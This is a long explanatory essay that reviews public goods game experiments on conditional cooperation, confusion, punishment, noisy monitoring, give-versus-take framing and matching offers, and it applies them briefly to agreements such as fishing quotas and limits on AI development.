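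The 2016 experiment was small, and its participants completed the strategy method only with computers. The Lausanne experiment was larger, and each of its 845 participants filled in one table for human partners and another for computers. They gave an average of 6.8 tokens to humans and 6.0 to computers. 76% were conditional cooperators with humans, and 69% were with computers too. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans but gave computers nothing. Some participants received a table for computers already filled with zeros, so they could choose the most profitable answer by leaving it unchanged. Even then, 37 out of 64 changed the entries so that their contributions rose with the computers'.

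These people may have understood the payoffs but treated the computers like people out of habit, or suspected that somebody was secretly collecting the money. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply that neither explanation would justify the usual interpretation. The same habit could also mislead people playing a one-off game with anonymous strangers, and those who distrust the instructions about computers might equally distrust the instructions about humans.

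Simpler games also suggest that people don't automatically treat machines as people. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, about 30% of participants shared money with another human, and about 24% shared with a machine when its earnings went to a person. Only 9% shared when nobody received the machine's earnings. When participants had no information about where the money went, 14% shared, which suggests that few of them assumed a hidden person would get it. People evidently distinguish between humans and machines when the choice is easy to understand, so the difficulty of the public goods game probably better explains why participants treated humans and computers almost identically in it.

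### The replies

The main rebuttal came from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They gave participants more training and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Participants then contributed more to humans than to computers, and the distribution of types differed significantly between the two. But 15–25% still cooperated conditionally with computers, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to social norms.

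Much of the disagreement since then has been about how to tell whether someone is confused. When Wang and colleagues asked how much a person should contribute to maximize their own benefit if the others have given 30 units in total, at most 4% of participants got it wrong. But in their second study, 74% got the question from the 2016 experiment wrong, which asks whether the amount that maximizes a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute.

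Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, argue that anyone who understands the game should answer both questions correctly. A participant might know that giving nothing pays best once the others have chosen, yet wrongly believe that their own choice can still influence the others in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in which about 40% of the 2,042 participants failed a question much like the easier one. The mix of types differed substantially between confused participants and the rest.

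In a second letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the training reduced confusion. In their reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for future experiments, but we can't infer from it how much confusion there was in the earlier ones.

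*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information, and concluded that errors do not necessarily raise estimates of cooperation. Fosgaard and Wengström note that some participants fail to see which choice is best for the group, and this mistake may lead them to give too little.

### Letting people decline to match

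The most informative recent experiment examines another source of error, the pressure to do what the experimenter seems to want. People asked how much they would contribute at each possible level of others' contributions may infer that their answers are supposed to rise. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, tested this with 259 people in Prague. They made the game as clear as they could by using groups of two, a full table of payoffs, paper tickets and a quiz that the experimenters checked individually.

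Half of the treatments also had "exit options". Instead of filling in a ticket for each possible contribution by their partner, participants could name a single fixed contribution or have one drawn at random from a range. In the placebo treatments, participants could make their contribution depend on a random number unrelated to their partner.

| Experiment | Conditional cooperators with real partners | Conditional cooperators with computers or a meaningless number |
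|---|---|---|
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | 76% | 69% |
| Katuščák and Miklánek, no exit options | 65% | 29% |
| Katuščák and Miklánek, exit options | 40% | 5% |

With exit options, the placebo figure fell to what random answers would produce, so the 40% who still matched a real partner are hard to dismiss as an artefact. They are the best available evidence that conditional cooperation is real, but they are far fewer than the 65% identified by the usual method. The true share may be somewhat higher than 40%, because the exit options also saved effort (one ticket instead of 11), and some people who would have matched may have taken the shortcut. That treatment had only 63 people, so the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way.

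Exit options also raised the share of free riders from 20% to 37%, and the share of people who gave a fixed positive amount whatever their partner did from 2% to 19%. The table may therefore partly explain why such fixed givers are rare in Thöni and Volk's review.

The difference between these estimates could decide whether a leader gains by setting an example. Suppose that conditional cooperators match a leader exactly and nobody else responds. In the four-person game, with its return of 0.4, a leader would gain an average of 0.14 tokens for each token given if 62% of people were conditional cooperators, but lose 0.12 if only 40% were. In the Prague game, the return was 0.75, so giving a token cost a net 0.25, and a leader would gain slightly even if only 40% were conditional cooperators. Most conditional cooperators match imperfectly, however, which could eliminate that small gain.

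## Why does cooperation decay, and what keeps it going?

Imperfect matching costs a leader money in a single round, and over many rounds its effect compounds. When people play the standard game repeatedly, they usually start by contributing about half of their tokens, and by the tenth round most give nothing. They may gradually learn that keeping their tokens pays better, or they may know this from the start but stop giving because the others give too little. If contributions are only beginners' mistakes, experience will eliminate them, but a better arrangement might keep people contributing if they stop because others disappoint them.

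### The restart effect

*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) tested the learning explanation on 70 University of Michigan students. They played ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5. Thirty, the "Partners", stayed in the same group throughout. The other 40, the "Strangers", changed groups at random after every round.

The design also tested whether people contribute strategically. A selfish player who understands the game might give in early rounds to encourage the others, then stop near the end. Only Partners could gain much from this, so if contributions were strategic, Partners would have given more than Strangers. They gave less, with their average contribution falling from 24.1 tokens to 5.8 over the ten rounds, while Strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2.

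At the end of the second of two runs of his experiment, Andreoni unexpectedly told the 15 Partners and 20 Strangers that they would start a new set of ten rounds, though he stopped them after three. Giving rose at first, although players who had learned that giving loses money should have continued to give little. The Partners' average returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round level, and six of the 15 gave exactly what they had given in round one. The Strangers' average rose from 9.9 to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 two rounds later.

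This restart effect counts against simple learning, because people don't forget how the game pays between rounds 10 and 11. The announcement seems to have given Partners new hope that their group would cooperate. Fifteen people in three groups is a small sample, but Rachel Croson's replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), also found a much larger rebound among Partners. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Andreoni cites an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which it persisted through 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each played with a new partner.

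The difference between Partners and Strangers has replicated less consistently. Partners gave more than Strangers in Croson's replication. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 comparisons. Four found more cooperation among Strangers, five found more among Partners and four found no difference. The paper also describes work by Palfrey and Prisbrey in which unexplained choices became rarer as contributions fell, so some of the decline may come from people making fewer mistakes.

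### Separating preferences from beliefs

Conditional cooperators may give less over time because they come to expect less of others, or because they always give less than they expect others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter measured both tendencies in 140 students in Zurich. The students filled in a contribution table, using the strategy method described in the previous section, and played ten rounds in groups of four that changed every round. In each round they guessed the other three's average contribution and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

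According to the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Another 12% had hump-shaped tables, and 10% fitted no pattern. Half the sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds, but the order made no significant difference to the answers, so ten rounds of falling contributions evidently didn't make people less willing to match.

Contributions nevertheless fell in all six sessions, by about 0.64 tokens a round from an average of 8. Beliefs fell too, and were nearly always higher than actual contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that students updated their beliefs as follows:

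belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × previous belief.

People adjust their expectations only part of the way towards what they have just seen. For example, a student who expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 5 would expect about 7.9 in the next round.

Students also gave somewhat more than their tables implied. Each contribution was roughly a weighted average of the table entry and what the student believed others would give. The table entry had more influence in the last five rounds than in the first five. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that students may have given extra early on to encourage others.

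### Why imperfect matching is enough

To find out which of these tendencies causes the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions about how players respond and how they form beliefs.

| How players contribute | How they form beliefs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They match their beliefs exactly | They expect the last contribution they saw | Stable at 8 |
| They match their beliefs exactly | They follow the estimated formula | Almost stable |
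| They follow the students' tables | They expect the last contribution they saw | Falls faster than in the experiment |
| They combine tables and beliefs as the students did | They follow the estimated formula | Falls as in the experiment |

Contributions fall because people give less than they expect from others, and their expectations then fall as contributions do. Growing pessimism alone would explain little of the decline. In the second row, where people match their expectations exactly, the belief formula would lower contributions only from 8 to about 7.9 over the remaining nine rounds.

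We can see this in a simpler calculation, which gives every player the students' average table:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' contribution.

Suppose everyone gives 8 in the first round and expects the others to repeat their last contribution. In the second round everyone gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4. They give 2.8 in the third round and 2.1 in the fourth, and contributions settle near 1.7. At that level, each player's contribution under the formula equals what the others give, so contributions stop changing.

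The actual decline was slower because students revised their beliefs gradually and gave more than their tables implied. The last column of the next table includes both tendencies in the calculation. It uses an opening belief of 10.7, the one consistent with a first contribution of 8.

| Round | Exact matching | Average table, others expected to repeat | Average table, estimated beliefs and weights |
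|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Every player in this calculation gives something, and contributions decline anyway. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that cooperation would unravel even without free riders, who only speed up the decline. The average table includes the free riders' zeros, but leaving them out doesn't change this conclusion. The multiplier rises from 0.425 to about 0.55 and the constant to about 1.24, so contributions fall more slowly and settle near 2.8, still far below 8.

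Free riders can also cause decay among people who match exactly. If a fixed group contains one free rider and three exact matchers, each matcher sees the other three members give, on average, two-thirds of what the matcher gave. The matchers' contributions therefore fall by a third each round, from 8 to 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4. Unless something else sustains contributions, cooperation is stable only if people match fully and nobody persistently gives less.

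### Punishment

The best-known remedy is to let people punish those who give too little. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the four-person game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, members saw what each other member had given and could then pay to assign them punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first point against a person cost the punisher one token, but the price per point rose, so ten points cost 30 tokens.

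A few punishment points can make free riding less profitable than contributing. If three full contributors each assign one point to a lone free rider, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 to 30.8, just below the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Each punisher pays one token and, in a single round, gets nothing back. Selfish players would therefore leave punishment to others, and because everyone could foresee this, the threat should have had no effect.

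| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, average of all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, average of all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 82.5% of students in fixed groups gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without punishment, 53% of the same students gave nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment was introduced and dropped as soon as it was removed, so the threat itself had an effect. *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair and colleagues, 2001) replicated the sharp rise.

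Members received more punishment the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In fixed groups, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points. After being punished, members of fixed groups who had given fewer than 20 tokens raised their contributions in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

Students also punished people they would never meet again, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine giving 16 tokens in a group where the other three members gave 14, 18 and 2. Their median anger rating towards the member who gave 2 was 6 on a seven-point scale.

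But punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the last. Changing groups took nine rounds to do better with punishment, and ended up earning about 10% more. A group that will interact only a few times may therefore lose more from punishment than it gains.

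### Communication

Talking costs much less than punishing. Talking doesn't change the payoffs, so selfish players in a single round should ignore any promises. But conditional cooperators contribute according to what they expect of others, and promises can raise those expectations if players believe them. Discussion also lets a group agree on a specific amount to contribute.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in a 1992 article, *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Their participants drew on a shared resource, and each did better if everyone held back. In the version where participants had the most to invest, groups that could not talk earned about a fifth of the maximum gain. One face-to-face discussion raised this to more than half, and repeated discussions raised it to nearly three-quarters. Groups that talked once and then adopted their own system of fines did better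 still.

### Grouping like with like

If conditional cooperators give less because freeriders do, separating the two should help sustain cooperation. *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (Gächter and Thöni, 2005) tested this with 231 students in groups of three, some of whom could also punish. The students first played one round without knowing what would follow. Gächter and Thöni then put the three highest contributors in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They told the students how they had formed the groups and what each new groupmate had given, and the groups then played ten rounds.

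Without punishment, sorted groups gave an average of 13.9 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.5 in random groups. The most cooperative third of the sorted groups gave 18.4. The most cooperative third of the random groups gave only 14.1, even though Gächter and Thöni picked those groups afterwards for having contributed the most. The middle third gave 15.0 when sorted and 9.7 when random, perhaps because cautious people give more once they know their group has no strong free riders.

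The lowest contributors, who had given an average of 0.8 tokens in the opening round, did better than Gächter and Thöni had expected. When grouped together, they gave substantial amounts until cooperation collapsed in the last round. They may have realized that nobody generous was left to exploit, and that they could earn more only by cooperating with each other.

Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, sorted 92 people in Trento into types using four measures. Contributions decayed in groups of free riders but remained high and fairly stable among cooperators and reciprocators. This need not contradict Fischbacher and Gächter's finding that cooperation decays even in groups without free riders. For the measure based on contribution tables, Burlando and Guala counted people as reciprocators only if they came within about 10% of matching exactly, and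 exact matchers are the people whose cooperation should last.

Sorting groups cooperators together but doesn't create more of them. It works in the laboratory because each group's public good benefits only that group. When a good benefits everyone, cooperators still have to share it with the free riders they excluded.

### Long and open-ended horizons

In theory, people who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation without fines, because they can threaten to stop contributing. Suppose the four-person game continues after each round with probability p. Everyone gives 20 tokens each round until somebody gives less, and after that nobody gives anything. A member who cheats by giving nothing earns 44 tokens instead of 32 in that round, a gain of 12, but earns 20 instead of 32 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so cheating brings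 no expected gain if p is at least one half.

This argument fails if the players know which round is the last. Nobody has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so selfish players will cheat whatever happened before. That means they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round.

Cooperation is possible in an open-ended game but far from assured. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by contributing alone. Andreoni notes that contributions had decayed in earlier experiments whether or not participants knew how long the game would last.

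A long horizon helps more when players can punish each other. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, had 339 students at the University of New South Wales play 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a student either kept all 20 of their tokens or gave them all to the group, and each token given returned 0.5 tokens to every member. When everyone could observe contributions accurately, groups without punishment gave an average of 5.6 tokens per member. Groups with standard punishment, in which each token spent on punishing took three from the target, gave 12.4.

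Ambrus and Greiner based their design on a 2008 experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, which showed why the length of the game matters. For roughly the first ten of its 50 rounds, punishment cost more than the added cooperation was worth. After that, groups kept contributions high with little actual punishment, and over the whole game they earned more on average than groups that could not punish.

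### When observation is noisy

In all these punishment experiments, people knew exactly what the others had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner also ran versions with unreliable records. When a student contributed, the others had a 10% chance of seeing a record of "no contribution". The records never showed a free rider as a contributor. Everyone knew these rules, and payoffs still depended on actual contributions. The experiment also included a strong form of punishment that took six tokens from the target for each token spent.

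| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, noisy records | Net earnings, accurate records | Net earnings, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Standard | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With noisy records and standard punishment, students contributed more than twice as much as they did without punishment but earned less. They earned 19.1 tokens a round, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that when records are noisy, standard punishment does harm and strong punishment roughly breaks even. The evidence for harm is weaker than the averages suggest, because a direct comparison of noisy groups with and without standard punishment showed no significant difference (p = 0.32). The evidence that noise reduced earnings in groups with standard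 punishment is stronger (p = 0.02).

Noise in contribution records makes punishment wasteful because some of it hits contributors. Contributors punished this way were less likely to contribute in the next round. Noise also makes punishment less effective against real free riders, who may reason that contributing won't protect them from a false record, or that others will hesitate to punish on doubtful evidence.

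As more people cooperate, a record of someone failing to contribute is more likely to be a false alarm. When 48% of people contribute, as in the noisy groups with standard punishment, only about 8% of "no contribution" records are false. That share rises to 29% when 80% contribute, as under strong punishment, and would reach 66% if 95% contributed. False alarms would also complicate the verification of limits on AI.

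Changing who decides on punishment may help. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), groups voted by majority on whether to punish a member. Voting raised cooperation and average earnings compared with individual punishment, mainly because it curbed the punishment of contributors. This held whether members saw each other's contributions accurately or with errors. Giving the power to a single member seems to achieve less. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016), doing so ended misdirected punishment but did not increase cooperation.

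Noise also disrupts cooperation between parties that copy each other's last move. Suppose two players both use tit for tat, so neither intends to defect first, but each intended move has a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. The first accidental defection provokes retaliation, which provokes further retaliation, until another accident breaks the cycle. By the eighth round, each player's chance of cooperating has fallen to 55%.

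Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber studied games with this error rate in a 2012 article, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a seven-in-eight chance of continuing after each round. When the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, people cooperated much more often, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving, returning to cooperation after a period of punishment.

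A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row will rarely do so by mistake, because the chance of two consecutive accidents is only 1 in 64. But a rival who recognizes this strategy can defect every other round without ever provoking retaliation.

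## Does it matter whether cooperating means giving or holding back?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people cooperated by paying into a shared project. A fishing fleet that leaves fish in the sea, or a state that slows its AI development, cooperates by holding back. Giving and holding back can have identical payoffs, but people in experiments often treat them differently. In the largest comparison, they were less willing to match each other's restraint than each other's contributions.

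### Two versions of one game

The standard four-person game, in which members decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into the project, uses the give frame. In the take frame, members start with nothing, the project already holds 80 tokens, and each member can withdraw up to 20. Tokens are worth the same as before, so a member's payoff in the take frame is

own withdrawal + 0.4 × (80 − sum of all four withdrawals).

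Withdrawing 15 tokens has the same effect as contributing 5. Replacing each withdrawal with "20 − contribution" gives the payoff formula for the give frame. The next table shows four members who each behave differently.

| Member | Contributes (give frame) | Withdraws (take frame) | Payoff in either frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 29 |
| D | 0 | 20 | 34 |

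In both frames the project ends up with 35 tokens and pays each member 14. Withdrawing everything is a dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about money, just as contributing nothing is in the give frame.

A selfish player should therefore behave the same way in both frames. So should an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality, because they care about the final division of the money, and both frames allow the same divisions. If behaviour differs, people must be responding to something besides the final payoffs or misunderstanding them. We might expect more cooperation in the take frame, because the good is already there and people tend to stick with the status quo.

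### Wording, starting point and available actions

Experiments on "framing" have changed three different things, sometimes all at once:

- The wording can change while everyone starts with the same tokens and makes the same choice. For example, the instructions may stress that contributing helps the others, or that failing to contribute harms them.
- The starting point can change, so that the tokens begin in the project instead of in private hands. Somebody who does nothing is then a full cooperator instead of a free rider.
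- The available actions can change, for instance if people can add tokens as well as withdraw them.

The best-known experiment changed only the wording, although later papers often describe it as a comparison of giving with taking. Andreoni (1995), in *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, gave each of 80 students 60 tokens a round to divide between a private and a group investment. They played ten rounds in groups of five that changed every round. A token put in the private investment earned its owner one cent, and a token put in the group investment earned every member of the group half a cent.

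Half of the students read that a group investment would benefit every member. The other half read that each private investment would reduce the other members' earnings by half a cent each, and that everyone would automatically receive 120 cents a round. This payment kept the payoffs identical in both versions, because a player would receive 120 cents from the other four players' tokens if they put them all in the group investment.

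Students who read the positive wording gave 33.6% of their tokens, and those who read the negative wording gave 16.2%. By the last round, these figures had fallen to 20.9% and 1.0%. Only one of the 80 students failed a test on the payoffs afterwards, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Andreoni concluded that the warm glow of helping others is stronger than the "cold prickle" of harming them. Park (2000) and, later, Fujimoto and Park (2010) also changed only the wording and found higher contributions with the positive version.

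Khadjavi and Lange (2015), in *Doing good or doing harm*, varied where the tokens started and what players could do with them. Their 160 students in Hamburg played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with a marginal return of 0.4. In the table, a person's contribution includes their quarter of any tokens that started in the group account and stayed there.

| Each person starts with | Group account starts with | Each person can | Average contribution | Share of choices that were as selfish as possible |
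|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Give up to 20 | 7.7 | 34% |
| 0 | 80 | Take up to 20 | 4.4 | 53% |
| 12 | 32 | Give up to 12 or take up to 8 | 7.2 | 45% |
| 12 | 32 | Give up to 12 | 12.8 | 25% |

People contributed less when they could only take than when they could only give, but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Two tests of the group averages gave p = 0.056 and p = 0.27. In a third version, where people could both give and take, they contributed almost as much as when they could only give, and significantly more than when they could only take (p = 0.04).

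In the last version, nobody could contribute less than 8, which partly explains the high average. People had the same opportunities to give as in the third version, but 87.5% gave something in the first round, compared with 65% in the third version, where they could also take. Khadjavi and Lange suggest that people judge an action by what else they could have done, so taking less than the maximum may feel like a good deed.

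The instructions for the pure taking version also emphasized transfers to the private account, which may have had some of the same effect as Andreoni's negative wording. When experimenters move the tokens but keep the wording positive, the difference in average contributions mostly disappears. Messer, Zarghamee, Kaiser and Schulze (2007) found no significant difference in a repeated game of this kind. In other such experiments, each frame produced more cooperation about half the time, and the gap was rarely large.

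In *Framing and free riding*, Cubitt, Drouvelis and Gächter (2010) studied how people react to one another's choices in a single round. The instructions for the take frame stated that withdrawing one token less would raise the group's income. For any given pattern of contributions, the frame did not change the emotions people reported or how much they punished each other.

Taking doesn't always make people more selfish. In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides some money and the other has no say. According to the meta-analysis *Taking games*, dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when they decided how much to take, and about 27.5% when they decided how much to give. But dictators have no contributions to match, so these games can't show whether taking weakens conditional cooperation.

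### Expectations and guilt

A frame can also change what people expect of each other. In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play*, Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2010) had 255 students in Bonn play a public goods game once in groups of three, with a marginal return of 0.5. After choosing, the students guessed what the other two had contributed and what those two had guessed about their partners.

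| Average out of 20 tokens | Give frame | Take frame |
|---|---|---|
| What students expected others to contribute | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| What they thought others expected | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| What they contributed | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The frame had a clear effect on both kinds of expectation and a weaker one on contributions (p = 0.065).

Dufwenberg and colleagues consider two ways in which expectations could affect contributions. One is reciprocity. The other is guilt, which they model as a cost for giving less than others expect:

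payoff in money − γ × (what others expect − own contribution).

The second term applies only when a person gives less than others expect. Below that level, each token contributed costs a net 0.5 in this game and removes γ units of guilt. Anyone with γ above 0.5 therefore contributes exactly what they think others expect. If the take frame lowers that amount from 8.1 to 5.3 tokens, such a person gives 2.8 tokens less, even though they dislike letting people down just as much.

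Students' contributions rose with both kinds of expectation, as these theories predict. But students who expected a lot from others usually thought others expected a lot too, so the experiment can't cleanly separate guilt from reciprocity. Students also stated their expectations after choosing, so some may have lowered them to justify giving little.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also told some students they were in a "community experiment" (*Gemeinschaftsexperiment*). This label reduced average contributions from 5.2 to 3.5. The researchers suspected that the word had unwelcome associations in Germany, so they repeated the give version with 48 students at St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong corporate identity. Under the community label, the St. Gallen students expected and contributed significantly more than the Bonn students had. With neutral wording, the two universities didn't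 differ significantly. The same label may therefore encourage cooperation in one country and discourage it in another.

### Providing a good and maintaining one

If a frame changes only what people expect others to do, better information about what others are doing should remove its effect. A frame that makes people less willing to match a known contribution is a harder problem. The strategy method can distinguish the two because it asks people how much they would contribute at each level of others' contributions, so their answers don't depend on what they expect others to do.

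Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017), in *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, used it with 876 students in Nottingham. Each student played either the give version (Provision) or the take version (Maintenance) of the four-person game set out above. They first filled in a table of contributions or withdrawals, then played either once or for 27 rounds without knowing how many there would be. The types below come from the 704 students who played without punishment.

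| Type | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 64% | 42% |
| Free riders | 17% | 28% |
| Others | 19% | 30% |

The share of conditional cooperators in Provision was close to the 62% average in Thöni and Volk's review. In Maintenance it was 22 percentage points lower, although participants in both responded to the same possible choices by others. The students who later played with punishment showed the same pattern.

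A gap this large could determine whether a leader gains from leading. If conditional cooperators match the leader exactly and nobody else responds, a leader in this game breaks even when half of the followers are conditional cooperators. On average, a leader would therefore gain in Provision but not in Maintenance.

The students' actual choices also left less of the public good in Maintenance, at least in the single round and in fixed groups. The next table shows the average number of tokens in the project after everyone had chosen, out of 80.

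| | Provision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 32.6 | 23.8 |
| 27 rounds, changing groups | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups | 16.9 | 10.6 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups with punishment | 44.1 | 43.1 |

Groups whose members changed ended up with very little of the good in both Provision and Maintenance. Keeping the same members roughly doubled the average size of the good in Provision but made no significant difference in Maintenance (p = 0.35). Repeated contact seems to have helped less when cooperating meant leaving tokens alone.

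Punishment closed the gap. Each punishment point cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. For a given shortfall, students punished each other more severely in Maintenance, and the punished students also responded more strongly. This is surprising, because Cubitt and colleagues found in *Moral judgments in social dilemmas* (2011) that people condemn a failure to give more strongly than a withdrawal of all support. Gächter and colleagues suggest that the harsher punishment made up for weaker voluntary cooperation. That may explain how the groups reached the same level of cooperation, but not why individuals paid more to punish behaviour that people tend to condemn less.

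### Why the results differ

Chance explains part of the disagreement between experiments. Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of the typical size in this literature by drawing 60 people per version from their own participants. Cooperation was lower in Maintenance in 70% of the simulations, so even if the effect is real, nearly a third of experiments this size would miss it or find the opposite. In their actual one-round experiment, the project was 27% smaller in Maintenance, but in the median simulation contributions were 11% lower, so the 27% figure may overstate the typical gap.

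Most earlier experiments compared only average contributions, which depend on people's expectations as well as their willingness to match. So two groups can have similar averages in a single round even though one has far fewer people who would respond to a generous partner.

It is less certain why people match less in Maintenance. Gächter and colleagues favour the explanation that doing nothing means different things in the two versions. A cooperator in Provision gives up tokens they already hold, which looks generous and invites others to reciprocate, while a cooperator in Maintenance leaves tokens in the shared pool, which others may hardly see as a favour. Being asked how much to take may also draw people's attention to what they could gain.

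Confusion could also explain the gap, since people may understand the payoffs better in one frame than in the other. Gächter and colleagues required students to pass a comprehension test, but they had no version with computer partners to show how much of the matching in each frame was deliberate. Anchoring seems a less likely cause, because someone who copies whatever number appears in the table would look like a conditional cooperator in both frames.

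*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) reports two further experiments in which people again behaved differently in Provision and Maintenance. It recommends treating the two as separate problems and testing in the field whether the laboratory results hold for environmental goods.

### Agreements to hold back

On this evidence, an agreement to hold back, such as a fishing quota or a cap on AI development, should attract less voluntary matching than an agreement to pay into a fund. A party that holds back will earn less goodwill than one that pays, so the agreement will depend more on penalties. Those penalties may not work if compliance is hard to observe.

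Unequal power may make this worse. In *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2013) compared three pairs of games with equivalent payoffs. Players with equal power achieved similar efficiency whether they provided a good or drew on one, but when power was unequal, efficiency was significantly lower when they drew on the good. Cox and colleagues note that reciprocity can explain this result, while a fixed concern for others' payoffs cannot.

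The evidence that negative wording reduces contributions is strong, at least among students. The evidence that people match restraint less than gifts is good but comes from fewer experiments. Applying the second finding to a negotiated agreement is much more speculative, because the students in Nottingham were anonymous and could not bargain or explain themselves.

It is also unclear which version of the game a real agreement resembles. Gächter and colleagues treat limits on carbon emissions as maintenance, since a stable climate already exists. But closing a working coal plant is visible and costly, so a government's partners may see it as a contribution. The partners' view of the default may matter more than whether the treaty uses the word "contribute" or "refrain".

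Negotiators have some control over whether cooperating means giving or holding back. They could describe a limit by its benefits to the other parties, or require each party to add something as well as hold back, for example by paying for inspections. In Hamburg, cooperation was as high when people could both give and take as when they could only give. That result is a reason to try such a design, but it comes from only ten groups of students, so it is weak evidence that the design will work.

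## Can offers to match each other get the good provided?

Conditional cooperators match other people's contributions without having promised to, and they often stop. A party can instead announce a matching rate in advance and bind itself to honour it. This makes the good cheaper for the party offered the match. The parties pay for this matching themselves. *Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Baker, Walker and Williams, 2006) tested the kind of donor match that charities use, in which an outsider supplies the extra money.

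### Guttman's two-stage game

The economist Joel Guttman set out the idea as a two-stage game in *Understanding Collective Action* (1978). In the first stage, each party announces the rate at which it will match the others' contributions. In the second, all parties know the rates and choose their direct contributions. Each then adds the matching contributions it owes.

In the two-party example, where G is the total provided, one more unit is worth 10 − G to each party and costs the party giving it 6. Without matching, both therefore stop when G reaches 4. If both have announced a matching rate of 1, each unit that A gives directly brings in another from B, so A gets two units for 6. A then stops when 2(10 − G) = 6, which gives a total of 7, the efficient amount.

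Matching doubles every direct contribution, so the direct contributions must add up to 3.5 units to provide 7. Each party ends up contributing the same amount however the direct contributions are divided, so neither gains by leaving them to the other. If A gives 3 units directly and B gives 0.5, for example, A also matches B's 0.5 and B matches A's 3. Each then contributes 3.5 units in total and has a payoff of 24.5.

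The same rate works for larger groups. With ten parties, each unit one party contributes brings in nine more from the others, so each unit of the good costs the giver 0.6. The total rises to 9.4, the efficient amount for a group that size.

### Why announce a rate of 1?

A promise to match costs money, so we also need to explain why a selfish party would make one. The next table shows what happens at different matching rates. We assume that the parties contribute equally where both contribute directly.

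| A's rate | B's rate | Who contributes directly | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Only A | 6.25 | 19.5 | 28.9 |
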